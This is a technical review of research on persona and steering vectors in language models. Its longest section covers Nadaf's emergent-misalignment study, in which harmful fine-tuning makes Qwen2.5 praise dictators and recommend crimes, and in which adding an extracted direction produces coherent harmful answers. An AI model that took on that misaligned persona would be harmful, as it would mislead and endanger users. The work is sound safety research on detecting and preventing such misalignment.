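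Other researchers have found other positions best. *The Geometry of Self-Other Distinction in Language Models*, a LessWrong post, reports that Chen and colleagues got the strongest steering from the response average when they introduced the standard procedure. In its own tests, the post reports strong effects from the end of the prompt and the start of the response, but very mild ones from the response average. This is weak evidence because the post gives no quantitative measurements and uses unusual vectors, each the difference between a direction for the model having a trait and a direction for the user having it. Even without the post, Chen and colleagues and Frising and Balcells disagree about which position steers best. Their experiments differ in model, traits, method and test, so a ranking of positions from one experiment is a poor guide to the ranking in another.

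### With and without an appended answer

Braun and colleagues compared directions from seven kinds of prompt at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), describes the experiment more fully. The experiment uses 36 multiple-choice datasets about personality, potentially dangerous behaviour, and political and ethical attitudes, so not all of the behaviours are personas. In one dataset, the model chooses between $10 now and $100 after a week.

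They use seven kinds of prompt. In three of them, the contrast comes from an instruction, five worked examples, or both, and they take the activation at the last prompt token. Another three are "prefilled" versions of these, which already end with an answer, such as the letter A or B, and they take the activation at that answer. The seventh kind is also prefilled and contains only the question and an answer.

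| Directions compared | Cosines |
|---|---|
| All seven kinds of prompt | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| The four prefilled kinds | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Prefilled, with an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| Not prefilled, with an instruction, examples or both | 0.32 to 0.44 |

The lowest cosine, 0.07, must be between a prefilled and a non-prefilled prompt, because no pair within either group has a cosine that low. Braun suggests that producing an answer requires different computation from producing the token after it. At the last prompt token, the model is about to choose between A and B, while at the answer letter the next token is probably a closing bracket.

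Token position explains only part of the difference. The three non-prefilled prompts all use the last prompt token, but their directions had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another. Whether a prompt brings out the behaviour by instruction or by example can change the direction considerably, even at the same position.

Sampling noise does not explain the low values either. Braun and colleagues used 250 examples for each direction. When they repeatedly sampled 200 to 500 examples for the same kind of prompt, the resulting directions had cosines above 0.99 with one another. With only 5 to 30 examples, the directions varied so much that they hid the differences between kinds of prompt.

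On average, all seven kinds of direction moved the model's answers the intended way, and none was consistently best. But for about a third of the test questions, steering made the intended answer less likely.

The directions tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. They agreed much less on individual questions. Results for the direction from five examples alone correlated negatively with results for many of the others.

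Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that two directions could differ only in parts that have no effect on the output. Such directions would help and harm the same questions. The two directions compared here did not help and harm the same questions, so at least some of the difference between them affects what the model does.

Prompts with instructions also produced stable directions from very few examples. Without prefilling, ten pairs of prompts were enough in most datasets to produce a direction with a cosine above 0.95 with the direction from the full data. A likely reason is that the same instructions recur throughout a dataset, so their wording contributes much the same difference to each pair. A stable direction can still contain an unwanted component, and these directions steered no better than the rest.

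The experiment covers one model and only multiple-choice questions. Each response is a single letter, so the results for prefilled prompts may not hold for an average over a paragraph.

### Description, dialogue and narration

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* compares directions obtained by presenting a persona in different ways. All of its directions come from averages over the generated tokens, so its cosines are not evidence about position, but they do show how far directions can differ when the position stays the same.

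The comparison covers one trait, evil. The description version uses the malicious and ethical accounts of Alex's character. In the dialogue version, the prompt contains example conversations, and the model writes Alex's next line in a new conversation. In the narration version, example stories establish the character, and the model continues a neutral scenario as a story.

In the open models OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, directions from any two presentations had a cosine below 0.5. For OLMo-3, the researchers repeated the extraction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4.1-mini. Directions from the same presentation but different judges had cosines of 0.93 to 0.99. When both the presentation and the judge differed, the cosines were 0.43 to 0.48.

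The directions nevertheless worked on one another's tests. The table gives the average steering effect in points on the 0-to-100 scale the judge uses to score each answer for evil. The combined direction pools responses from all three presentations.

| Model | Direction from | Description test | Dialogue test | Narration test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 | 12.8 |
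| OLMo-3 | Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| OLMo-3 | Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 | 12.2 |
| OLMo-3 | Combined | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| Apertus | Description | 25.9 | 14.5 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Apertus | Dialogue | 12.7 | 18.6 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| Apertus | Narration | 23.0 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 18.5 |
| Apertus | Combined | 21.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 17.8 |

In OLMo-3, every effect was statistically significant except the dialogue direction's effect on the narration test. In Apertus, the best direction for each test was the one from the same presentation, which suggests that the directions contain something specific to the presentation as well as something they share. In OLMo-3, by contrast, the narration direction had the largest effect on the dialogue test.

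The ranking of the presentations depends on the judge. In OLMo-3, the dialogue direction had the lowest average score when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge but the highest when DeepSeek was, at 21.0 against 15.9 for description and 15.3 for narration. The description direction had a small lead with GPT-4.1-mini, but its answers were less coherent, averaging 56 out of 100 for coherence against about 71 for the other two directions.

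One possible reason for the low cosines is that evil is not a single disposition. The researchers sorted the steered answers into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm from a wounded ego, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure, or sadism. In OLMo-3, harm as a means to an end was the most common category with every direction. The description direction produced more wounded-ego answers, and the dialogue direction produced more idealism and very little sadism. But in Apertus, the dialogue direction made sadism more prominent, so no presentation reliably brings out one kind of evil.

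If a trait has several facets, the trait component is not the same vector in every reading. Two directions could then differ even if researchers removed the components due to wording, role-following and response text from both.

### How to interpret a cosine

A cosine of 1 is usually too strict a baseline for comparing directions read at different token positions, because directions for the same trait can differ even when they are read at the same position. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) provides a more realistic baseline. For each of 388 traits, it used up to five pairs of characters, with one character high on the trait and the other low, and computed a direction from each pair using the response average at layer 20. Directions for the same trait from different pairs had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions for randomly chosen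 different traits. This correlation is almost identical to a cosine for vectors of this kind.

Changing only the characters can therefore lower the agreement to about 0.6. Against that baseline, a cosine of 0.45 between two presentations of evil is a moderate disagreement, though 0.07 is still very low. The baseline will depend on the model and the traits.

Noise can lower a cosine too. Let $r_u$ be the cosine between two independent estimates of the same direction $u$, and $r_v$ the same for $v$. If the noise is random and unrelated between estimates, the measured cosine is approximately

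$$\cos(\hat{u}, \hat{v}) \approx \cos(u, v)\sqrt{r_u r_v}$$

where $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{v}$ are the estimates. With $r_u = 0.9$ and $r_v = 0.6$, a true cosine of 0.65 would appear as 0.48.

This could affect the comparison of presentations, because 72% of the generated pairs passed the filter for description but only 28% for narration and 14% for dialogue, and a direction computed from fewer responses is noisier. The high agreement between judges does not rule this out, since two judges who filter the same pool of responses will keep many of the same ones.

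The cosine between two directions does not identify what they share, even when it is measured precisely. In OLMo-3, the cosine between the description and dialogue directions was about 0.47. Both could have a cosine of 0.69 with the true evil direction and nothing else in common. One could also be exactly the evil direction, while the other has a cosine of 0.47 with it. Or neither could contain evil, and they could share only harsh vocabulary. The steering results make this last possibility less likely, but they do not show whether one direction is closer to evil than the other.

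Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof implies that two directions can steer equally well even if the cosine between them is low. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* gives an example that compares directions from different points in training rather than different token positions. Its earliest directions, from about 0.22% of the way through OLMo-3's pretraining, had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but early directions could still steer the finished chat model.

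A high cosine, in turn, can come from a shared confound. In multiple-choice datasets the obvious one is the answer letter. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomises whether A or B is the answer that shows the behaviour, so that the direction does not simply represent the letter. Random assignment rarely balances exactly, though. If A shows the behaviour in 135 of 250 examples and B in the other 115, the average difference still contains

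$$\frac{135 - 115}{250} = 8\%$$

of the difference between the letters. Two directions from the same 250 examples would contain the same 8%, and this would raise their cosine even if they had no behaviour in common. Directions from the three prefilled prompts with instructions or examples had the highest cosines in Braun's comparison, and all of them come from activations at the answer. Some of their agreement may come from the answers themselves.

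Researchers can also detect some confounds by comparing different traits. If the extraversion direction from the prompt agrees with the openness direction from the response as closely as with the extraversion direction from the response, the agreement has little to do with extraversion. In Frising and Balcells' study, the SVD directions do badly on this comparison, but the regression directions do well because they align across positions for the same trait and overlap little between traits.

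Another option is to compare how the traits relate to one another. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* does this for prompts that name only a trait, only a character, or both. For each kind of prompt, the researchers correlated the directions for 220 traits with one another and compared the resulting pattern with a human reference. All three patterns matched it better than any of 10,000 random rearrangements. The same method could compare token positions, and two positions could yield similar patterns even if the cosine similarity between their directions for each trait was low.

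Neither method removes trait-specific confounds. Descriptions of extraversion use different words from descriptions of openness, so a direction that encodes only this vocabulary could align across token positions and still differ between traits. It could also reproduce the relations between traits, because people tend to describe similar traits in similar words.

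## Same response text, different described speaker

When researchers compare directions from different token positions, the role instruction and the response text usually change together. In a July 2026 experiment, Nadaf keeps the response text the same and changes only the description of its speaker. The experiment also tests whether the resulting directions affect behaviour, including when the prompt contains no role instruction.

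Its subject is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers about unrelated subjects. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this behaviour disappeared. Nadaf favours the explanation that the model already represents what kind of author is writing, and that bad training data changes this author on every subject. Nadaf looks for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning.

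### Extracting the subspaces

Nadaf uses 12 questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Each question has its own pair of speaker descriptions. The two descriptions use the same sentence except for one phrase, which describes a reckless writer in one and a cautious writer in the other. The two phrases are matched in length.

The model writes one neutral response to each question, always choosing the most probable next token, and then processes the identical response after each description. Subtraction gives one vector for every pair $p$ at every layer $\ell$:

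$$v_{p,\ell} = a^{\text{reckless}}_{p,\ell} - a^{\text{cautious}}_{p,\ell}$$

where each $a$ is an average over the response tokens.

Each domain has 288 of these vectors, one for each of the 12 pairs at each of the 24 layers from 12 to 35. Nadaf uses singular-value decomposition to find the four perpendicular directions that account for most of their combined squared length, rather than averaging the vectors into one persona direction. These four directions span a rank-4 subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. A subspace can represent several facets of recklessness that a single vector would merge. However, activations are much larger at some layers than at others, so the layers with the largest differences probably dominate the pooled result.

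For comparison, Nadaf builds subspaces for style and topic in the same way. The style subspaces use 12 contrasts, such as formal against casual and terse against florid, and the topic subspaces use 12 ways of framing the subject. An earlier version used one formal-casual pair in every domain, which made style look more uniform than it is.

### Overlap between domains

If the model has a general representation of a reckless author, the subspaces from different domains should be similar. Let $U_i$ be the matrix whose four columns are the directions for domain $i$. The overlap is

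$$\Omega = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{4}\,\lVert U_i^{\top}U_j\rVert_F^2$$

The entries of $U_i^{\top}U_j$ are the cosines between the directions of one domain and those of another. The formula squares these cosines, sums them, divides by the number of directions, and averages over the six pairs of domains. The result is 1 if all the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two subspaces at 45° to each other in every direction have an overlap of $\cos^2 45° = 0.5$. Two random subspaces of this size have an average overlap of 4/5120, or 0.00078.

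| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Typical angle | Multiple of the random value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 45° | 657 |
| Style | 0.801 | 25° | 1,026 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 50° | 583 |

The persona overlap is consistent across domain pairs, ranging from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports. But random subspaces are a weak comparison because they hardly overlap in 5,120 dimensions. Even the overlap for the topic contrast is 583 times the random value. Persona overlaps more than topic (p = 0.0017), which is better evidence that the domains share something about the speaker, though the difference is modest.

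Nadaf also combines the four persona subspaces into a rank-8 "shared core", which captures between 89% and 94% of each one. These figures are high partly because the core is built from those same subspaces. Even if the four had nothing in common, the best eight of their 16 directions would capture 50% on average.

Shared wording could explain some of the overlap. If the descriptions use similar phrases in every domain, any trace of those phrases in the response tokens would look much the same in medicine as in finance.

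Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), another study of Qwen2.5 models, finds less overlap between persona directions. It compares directions for harmful fine-tuning data about code, medicine, finance and sports. Only the code and medicine directions share a substantial component, with a similarity of 0.27 to 0.29 after whitening, a rescaling that stops directions with large natural variation from dominating. The directions may agree less because they correspond to different kinds of training data rather than variations on one sentence.

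The measures differ too, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Nadaf compared three harmful fine-tuned models and found that the shifts in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for matched random changes. That comparison involves no speaker descriptions, so shared phrasing cannot explain the similarity.

### Why containment is a fairer test than overlap

Style has a higher overlap than persona, but this doesn't show that the persona subspace is only a weaker version of a style subspace. $\Omega$ measures how little a contrast changes from one domain to another. We should expect style to score highly, because formal and casual language differ in much the same way whether the subject is medicine or code. Two contrasts could each have an overlap of 1 whether they were identical or perpendicular to each other.

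The containment statistic compares the two contrasts directly. It uses their rank-8 shared cores:

$$X = \frac{1}{8}\,\lVert U_{\text{persona}}^{*\top}U_{\text{style}}^{*}\rVert_F^2$$

If the persona core lay entirely inside the style core, the containment $X$ would be 1. It measured 0.182 for style and 0.097 for topic, compared with 0.0016 for random subspaces. Nadaf had decided in advance to treat persona as distinct only if containment was below 0.30 and the persona overlap was more than twice the containment. Both conditions hold for style, where containment is 0.182 and the persona overlap of 0.513 is 2.8 times as large.

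Nadaf also divided the eight persona and style subspaces into two arbitrary groups of four and recalculated the containment. Only 70 such divisions exist, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.014. The observed p-value was 0.015.

$X$ gives all eight directions equal weight, so it does not show that 82% of the persona difference has nothing to do with style. The directions' squared cosines with the style core add up to 8 × 0.182, or 1.46, and Nadaf reports that only the first one or two are appreciable. If two of them account for nearly all of this total, they average 0.73, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.85. So one or two directions in the persona core are largely stylistic, and the others hardly at all.

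Those one or two directions could account for much of the difference between personas. The persona differences have a stable rank of 2.0 to 2.3, which by the usual definition means that the strongest direction in each domain accounts for 43% to 50% of their squared length. If that direction is one of the stylistic ones, style makes up far more than 18% of the difference between the reckless and cautious readings. Nadaf does not report whether it is. Weighting each direction by its share of the squared length would show how much of the difference is stylistic.

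The words of the response are the same, so any stylistic part would have to come from the descriptions, perhaps because the model represents how a reckless writer would normally write.

### Removing the directions during fine-tuning

Two subspaces can be distinct without either affecting behaviour. Nadaf therefore ran interventions using a separate set of directions, called the carrier, rather than the subspaces pooled across layers. The carrier has up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and Nadaf extracted and saved it before training any of the models in these tests.

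The main test removes the carrier while the model learns from risky financial advice. If the columns of $Q_\ell$ are the carrier's directions at layer $\ell$, the operation at every token is

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell - Q_\ell Q_\ell^{\top}h_\ell$$

This operation sets the activation's component along each carrier direction to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Nadaf switches it off before testing the model, so the tests measure what the model learned without the carrier.

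The test uses 83 distinct questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. Answers about the training topic do not count, because the test is meant to show whether bad behaviour has spread to other topics.

| What the researcher removed | When | Misaligned answers |
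|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n/a | 27.7% |
| Carrier | During fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace | During fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Carrier without its overlap with the assistant direction | During fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Carrier | While a fine-tuned model generates | 17.7% |
| Random subspace | While a fine-tuned model generates | 28.2% |

The first three results come from 2,100 answers each, over three training runs. After a second pass through the training data, removal still reduced misaligned answers from 25.3% to 0.02%. When the training data encouraged dangerous sports, removal reduced them from 25.9% to 0.0%.

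The random subspace has the same number of directions as the carrier, and Nadaf removes it at the same layers. But a random four-dimensional subspace contains only 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average, while the carrier contains much more. Removing any heavily used subspace might have disrupted the fine-tuning. Nadaf acknowledges that the study lacks a control subspace used as heavily as the carrier, and that all the runs used the same random subspace.

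Removal also prevented the model from learning the financial advice. It reduced the share of answers on the training topic that showed the bad behaviour from 90.2% to zero, whereas Nadaf had set a maximum acceptable loss of five percentage points. Both outcomes depend on the judge's alignment score, so an intervention that raises this score for every answer will reduce both to zero.

The carrier may represent misalignment, or it may be something the model needs in order to represent any bad character, including one that a user asks for. Nadaf has a set of 120 prompts that could help distinguish these explanations, including requests for villain dialogue, but did not run it on this model. The model might also have learned the bad advice in a form that appears only when the carrier is absent, which the tests would not have shown because the removal was switched off first.

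Removing a direction also differs from pushing activations away from it. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt did both. When they steered a model with 7 billion parameters away from its persona direction during fine-tuning, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. They attribute the rise to fine-tuning compensating for the push. The steering experiment used one training run per condition. Removing the direction reduced broad misalignment at two other model sizes, under a different fine-tuning method.

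### Adding and removing the directions during generation

Removing the carrier from an already misaligned model had a smaller effect. It eliminated 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), while removing a random subspace eliminated none. The fine-tuned model may produce bad answers in ways that do not depend on the carrier, or removal at three layers may be too weak. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

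Nadaf also added the carrier to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. This test used only the strongest direction at each of the three layers, scaled to the typical length of that layer's activations, so a dose of 0.30 adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation.

| Dose | Misaligned answers, carrier | Misaligned answers, random vector | Coherent answers, carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
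| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% | 98.1% |

At a dose of 0.50, only 4.7% of answers were still coherent. The height of the curve also depends on the counting method. At a dose of 0.30, the same answers give 50.4% if each answer has equal weight instead of each question, and 58.3% if answers about the training topic also count. The curve rises with dose under all three methods.

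These tests are better evidence for a trait component than the geometry is. The fine-tuned models answered without a system prompt, so they had no speaker description for the carrier to encode and no role instruction to follow. Removing the carrier still reduced their misalignment. At least part of the difference between the reckless and cautious readings is therefore also active in models that training has made harmful.

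The size of that part remains unknown. Removing a subspace can work if any of its directions matters, even if the others represent wording or role-following. Steering is also limited because, as Venkatesh and Kurapath described, directions with different contents can produce similar behaviour.

### Overlap with the assistant direction

The two descriptions probably require different amounts of role-following, because a cautious and helpful writer is close to the model's usual character. Nadaf's data are consistent with this. The carrier has an average cosine of 0.565 with the model's assistant direction, so about a third of its squared length ($0.565^2 = 0.32$) lies along that direction. Lu and colleagues found the default assistant at one end of this axis and other roles further along it.

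This overlap could mean that the carrier contains a good deal of role-following. It could also come from the trait itself. Developers train assistants to be careful, so a direction for recklessness would point away from the assistant even if no one had asked for a role. The cosine is consistent with both explanations.

Nadaf tested whether the overlap was responsible for the effect on misalignment by taking the assistant direction out of the carrier and removing only the remainder during fine-tuning. The model still gave 0.0% misaligned answers, and its average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 for the unmodified fine-tuned model. So removing the part of the carrier outside the assistant direction is enough to prevent misalignment.

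However, the remaining part may still include some role-following, because the assistant direction is an average over many roles and also includes a manner of speaking. The overlapping part may also matter. If both parts are necessary for fine-tuning to make the model misaligned, removing either would prevent it, and Nadaf did not try removing the assistant direction alone. The injection test also did not include the adjusted carrier, so it is unclear whether it can cause misalignment by itself. Nadaf labels the cosine and the result for the adjusted carrier as stored values that no one has recalculated, whereas the main removal results have passed such a check.

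A better control for role-following would use two descriptions equally far from the assistant, such as a reckless pirate and a cautious pirate. If the direction kept its effect on misalignment but lost most of its overlap with the assistant direction, the original overlap probably came from role-following.

### Being harmful and portraying someone harmful

Nadaf came closer to testing the distinction between a trait and a role by extracting two sets of directions. The first came from identical responses that followed descriptions of either a misaligned or an aligned assistant. The second came from prompts in which the assistant stayed helpful but had to quote either a villain or a neutral character.

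The two sets were nearly perpendicular. When Nadaf removed the part of the first direction that lay along the second set, about 99% of the first direction remained at each of three layers. The model therefore represents a harmful assistant differently from a helpful assistant quoting a villain.

The behavioural result was less clear. Nadaf edited six of the model's weight matrices to remove the remaining direction from their outputs, and measured the effect on a margin, the log-probability of a harmful continuation minus that of a harmless one. If the direction represented only the disposition, the edit should have lowered the margin for misaligned answers more than the margin for portraying bad characters.

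| Direction the edit removed | Drop in misalignment margin | Drop in portrayal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful assistant, without the portrayal part | 0.233 | 0.460 |
| Harmful assistant, unadjusted | 0.424 | 0.833 |
| Strongest portrayal direction | 0.048 | 0.799 |

The edit lowered the portrayal margin more, but the result is inconclusive because the confidence interval for the difference of 0.227 runs from 0.838 in that direction to 0.347 in the other. These small effects are also imprecise. The directions in the first two rows are almost identical, yet the drops in the second row are nearly twice as large as those in the first.

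The edits may be too weak. In a related test, Nadaf removed the whole carrier from the output of the same six matrices and repeated the extraction. The new directions had cosines between 0.984 and 0.988 with the old ones. Other parts of the model evidently still write the speaker description into the response tokens, so editing these six matrices gives little evidence about what would happen without the direction.

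### What identical text leaves uncontrolled

Using the same response text rules out differences in what was said, but the system prompts still differ. Nadaf matches the descriptive phrases in length and records the remaining difference in prompt length.

The vocabulary is harder to match because one prompt contains "reckless" and "harmful" and the other contains "cautious" and "helpful". Activations at every response token can carry information about these words, so a direction could represent harmful language earlier in the conversation rather than a harmful speaker. One could test this by mentioning both a reckless writer and a cautious writer in each prompt and changing only which one is speaking. The two prompts would then use the same words, and any remaining difference would depend on which writer is the speaker.

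A model can also encode a description without acting on it. The model does not choose the words of the response during extraction, so we cannot tell whether it would have given reckless advice. The standard procedure addresses this by discarding responses that do not show the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes this filter as required for a meaningful direction.

Because every description is paired with the same neutral response, researchers cannot filter responses by whether the model followed the description. This avoids selecting only cases where the model obeyed, but it gives descriptions the model would ignore or refuse as much weight as those it would follow. The injection test shows that adding the direction at sufficient strength can change behaviour, but not that the descriptions alone move activations far enough to do so.

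A direct test would be to let the model answer freely under each description and score the answers for recklessness. If the descriptions that produced the most reckless answers also produced the largest shifts during teacher forcing, the reading would be closer to a measure of how the model is disposed to act.

### The problem of unlikely text

Some of the extracted direction could also represent a mismatch between the described speaker and the response, because a neutral answer probably fits a careful speaker better than a dangerously reckless one. This is an inference from the design, and Nadaf does not test it.

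The mismatch might also weaken the trait part, because a sensible answer gives more and more evidence that the speaker is not reckless. If the model takes this into account, the difference between the two passes should shrink over the response, and an average over all its tokens would understate the initial effect of the description. Alternatively, the model might come to represent a different character, a reckless person who is pretending to be careful.

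The size of the problem is easy to measure. For a response with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ to a question $q$, the average gap in log-probability is

$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid \text{cautious}, q, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid \text{reckless}, q, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A value near zero would mean that the response is about equally likely from either speaker. Even a small gap adds up, though. With an invented value of 0.2 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens would be $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely from the cautious speaker. Calculating $G$ requires no extra passes through the model, because the two existing passes can also produce these probabilities.

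A large gap would show that mismatch was possible, but not how much of the direction it accounts for. For that, a researcher could repeat the extraction with a reckless response as the shared text. Let $s$ be the effect of the description itself and $m$ the effect of a poor fit between description and text. With the neutral response, the poor fit occurs under the reckless description, and with the reckless response it occurs under the cautious one. If its effect is equally large in both cases, the two extracted vectors are

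$$d_{\text{neutral}} = s + m, \qquad d_{\text{reckless}} = s - m$$

Half the sum of the two vectors is $s$, and half their difference is $m$. The effects may not be equally large in practice, but a cosine near 1 between the vectors would suggest that mismatch contributes little.

The direction is unlikely to represent mismatch alone, because injecting it produced coherent, harmful answers to almost half the questions, and there is no obvious reason why a vector that only signalled surprising text would do that. But the direction could represent both recklessness and surprise, in which case a monitor based on it might raise false alarms whenever a model processed unusual text.

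### How far the result extends

Nadaf measured only one model, which had already been through chat and safety training, and all the fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation. The experiment cannot show whether the subspace came from pretraining or from the later training that produced the assistant. Drake and Eberstadt report a persona direction that is readable before that later training, but its similarity to the direction in the finished model is only about 0.31 after whitening.

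The experiment shows that a reading from response tokens can capture something with a specific effect on behaviour even when the response text is held constant. It does not establish that response tokens give a better reading than prompt tokens, because Nadaf reports no matching extraction from prompt tokens. The last prompt token might capture the same thing. To test this, a researcher could subtract that token's activation in one condition from its activation in the other and run the same interventions with the result. The token is the same in both conditions, and both passes already compute its activation.

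## Where response tokens get the persona from

In Nadaf's experiment, the description of the speaker changes the activations at the response tokens even though the response stays the same. Information from the description can only reach those tokens through attention. At each layer, the model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. The key affects how strongly later tokens attend to that position, and the value is the information they receive from it. The model stores both in a key-value cache, which it uses each time it processes a new token.

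A response token could get the persona from the last prompt token, the role instruction, other parts of the prompt, or earlier parts of the response. The source affects what each reading can capture. If response tokens relied on a complete summary at the last prompt token, a reading there would contain everything about the persona that mattered for the response. If they keep using the instruction itself, an average over the response will also reflect the instruction's wording and the act of following it, however long the response is.

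### Removing the persona at the last prompt token

Xu's test of whether persona and task effects add, described earlier, uses four prompts of the form "As X, do Y", where X is a persona and Y a task. Let $h_{XY}$ be the activation for a new persona and a new task, with B in place of either letter for the baseline. The baseline task asks for advice on a difficult decision. The persona difference, the task difference and the interaction are then

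$$\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB}, \qquad I = (h_{XY} - h_{BB}) - \Delta_X - \Delta_Y$$

Xu measures these at the last prompt token and the first two generated tokens. The generated tokens are the same after all four prompts, because they are taken from the model's answer to the full prompt. The persona difference at each of them is therefore read from a single token of a shared response. That response may not suit the prompts being compared. For example, it might be the start of a haiku when both prompts asked for advice.

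The sum $h_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$ substituted well for $h_{XY}$ if the layer was not too late, in 12 combinations of short personas and tasks and in 48 with longer personas. However, the persona text stayed in the prompt, so the model could still get the persona from there.

A test on longer answers suggests that it does. Xu edits the last prompt token at one layer near the middle of the model, lets the model write 80 tokens, and looks for words that go with each persona, such as "scalability" for a software engineer or "symptoms" for a doctor. The test combines eight personas with three tasks in which the model reviews a plan or design.

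| Condition | Answers with at least one marker word | Average number of different markers |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, no edit | 16 of 24 | 1.21 |
| Sum of the separate effects substituted | 14 of 24 | 0.92 |
| Persona difference subtracted | 15 of 24 | 0.96 |
| No persona text, no edit | 1 of 24 | 0.08 |

Deleting the persona text removes nearly all the markers, but subtracting the persona difference at the last prompt token removes hardly any. Xu concludes that response tokens get the persona by attending to the persona text, which the subtraction does not change.

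The same result undermines another of Xu's conclusions, that the substituted sum carries the persona into the answer. Xu expected the count to fall after the subtraction, but it didn't. An activation without the persona difference does just as well, so a score of 14 out of 24 shows little about the sum.

The markers are also a rough measure. Xu chose them from the persona descriptions, so a model that merely repeated words from its prompt would score well. The edit applies to only one layer, so the last prompt token can take in the persona again at later layers.

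### Moving the persona into another prompt

Xu also tried the reverse, inserting the persona's activation into a prompt that gives the same task to "a thoughtful person". If the last prompt token held a complete summary of the persona, the model should then behave as if the prompt contained the full description.

Inserting the sum of the separate effects moved the model's predictions only slightly toward its predictions under the real persona prompt. With no substitution, the median KL divergence from those predictions was 3.05. Inserting the sum reduced it to 2.84, closing about 7% of the gap, and inserting the true activation from the persona prompt reduced it to 2.64, closing about 13%. Inserting the sum at several layers at once did not help much either, with a median of 2.81 for three layers and 3.01 for nine.

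The KL divergence covers ten predictions, and the last prompt token directly produces only the first. If all ten contributed equally and the transplant corrected only the first, the transplant would close 10% of the gap. The result for the true activation is close to that figure, although Xu does not report the divergence for each token.

Xu inserted the true activation at only one layer. Inserting it at every layer would be a cleaner test. The first prediction would then be exactly right, because it depends only on the final activation at that position. Any remaining divergence would show how much later predictions depend on the rest of the prompt.

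Xu's results suggest that the last prompt token summarises what the model needs for its next step, while later response tokens continue to use persona information from earlier in the prompt. A reading taken from response tokens with the role instruction in context is therefore still influenced by that instruction.

The last prompt token can still contain persona information even though the transplant failed. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) transfers activations at this position from prompts with identity cues into neutral ones. It uses the last token because attention has already mixed information from the whole prompt into it, and because using a single position avoids having to align prompts of different lengths. But later tokens may not rely on the information present there, which could be why Frising and Balcells' last-token directions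 detected personality well but steered it poorly.

### A learned token that replaces the system prompt

A single trained vector can reproduce most of the effect of a long role instruction. In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) train one vector for each system prompt and replace the prompt with it, keeping the language model's weights fixed.

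The training has two goals. First, the model should be able to reproduce the system prompt from the vector when a special "reconstruct" token follows it. Second, the model's predictions with the vector should match its predictions with the full prompt at each token of responses it wrote under the full prompt. The second goal has nine times the weight of the first. Training on 100 to 180 user queries is enough, and nobody has to write example answers.

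One test uses 95 characters from RoleLLM, a role-play benchmark, with system prompts of about 337 tokens. GPT-4o compares each response with a reference response from GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of responses that win. The last column below gives the share of the full prompt's improvement that the learned token recovers.

| Model | No system prompt | Full prompt | Learned token | Improvement recovered |
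|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.67 | 47.56 | 46.71 | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.77 | 65.42 | 66.51 | 105% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.37 | 69.29 | 66.17 | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.75 | 94.50 | 92.87 | 97% |

Dong and colleagues instead divide the token's score by the full prompt's score, which gives at least 95% for every model. That measure overstates the token's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which reaches 87% with no system prompt. The token still works well in the other three models.

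The learned token enters the model before the first layer, at the start of the conversation. Every layer computes a key and a value for it, so every later token, including those in the user's question, can attend to it. Xu's copied activation enters partway through the model's layers, at the end of the prompt, so the question's tokens cannot attend to it and response tokens can do so only at later layers.

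The two vectors are also produced differently. Training adjusts the learned token until it produces the right predictions over whole responses, whereas a copied activation is what the model computed at one position, where its immediate use was to predict one token.

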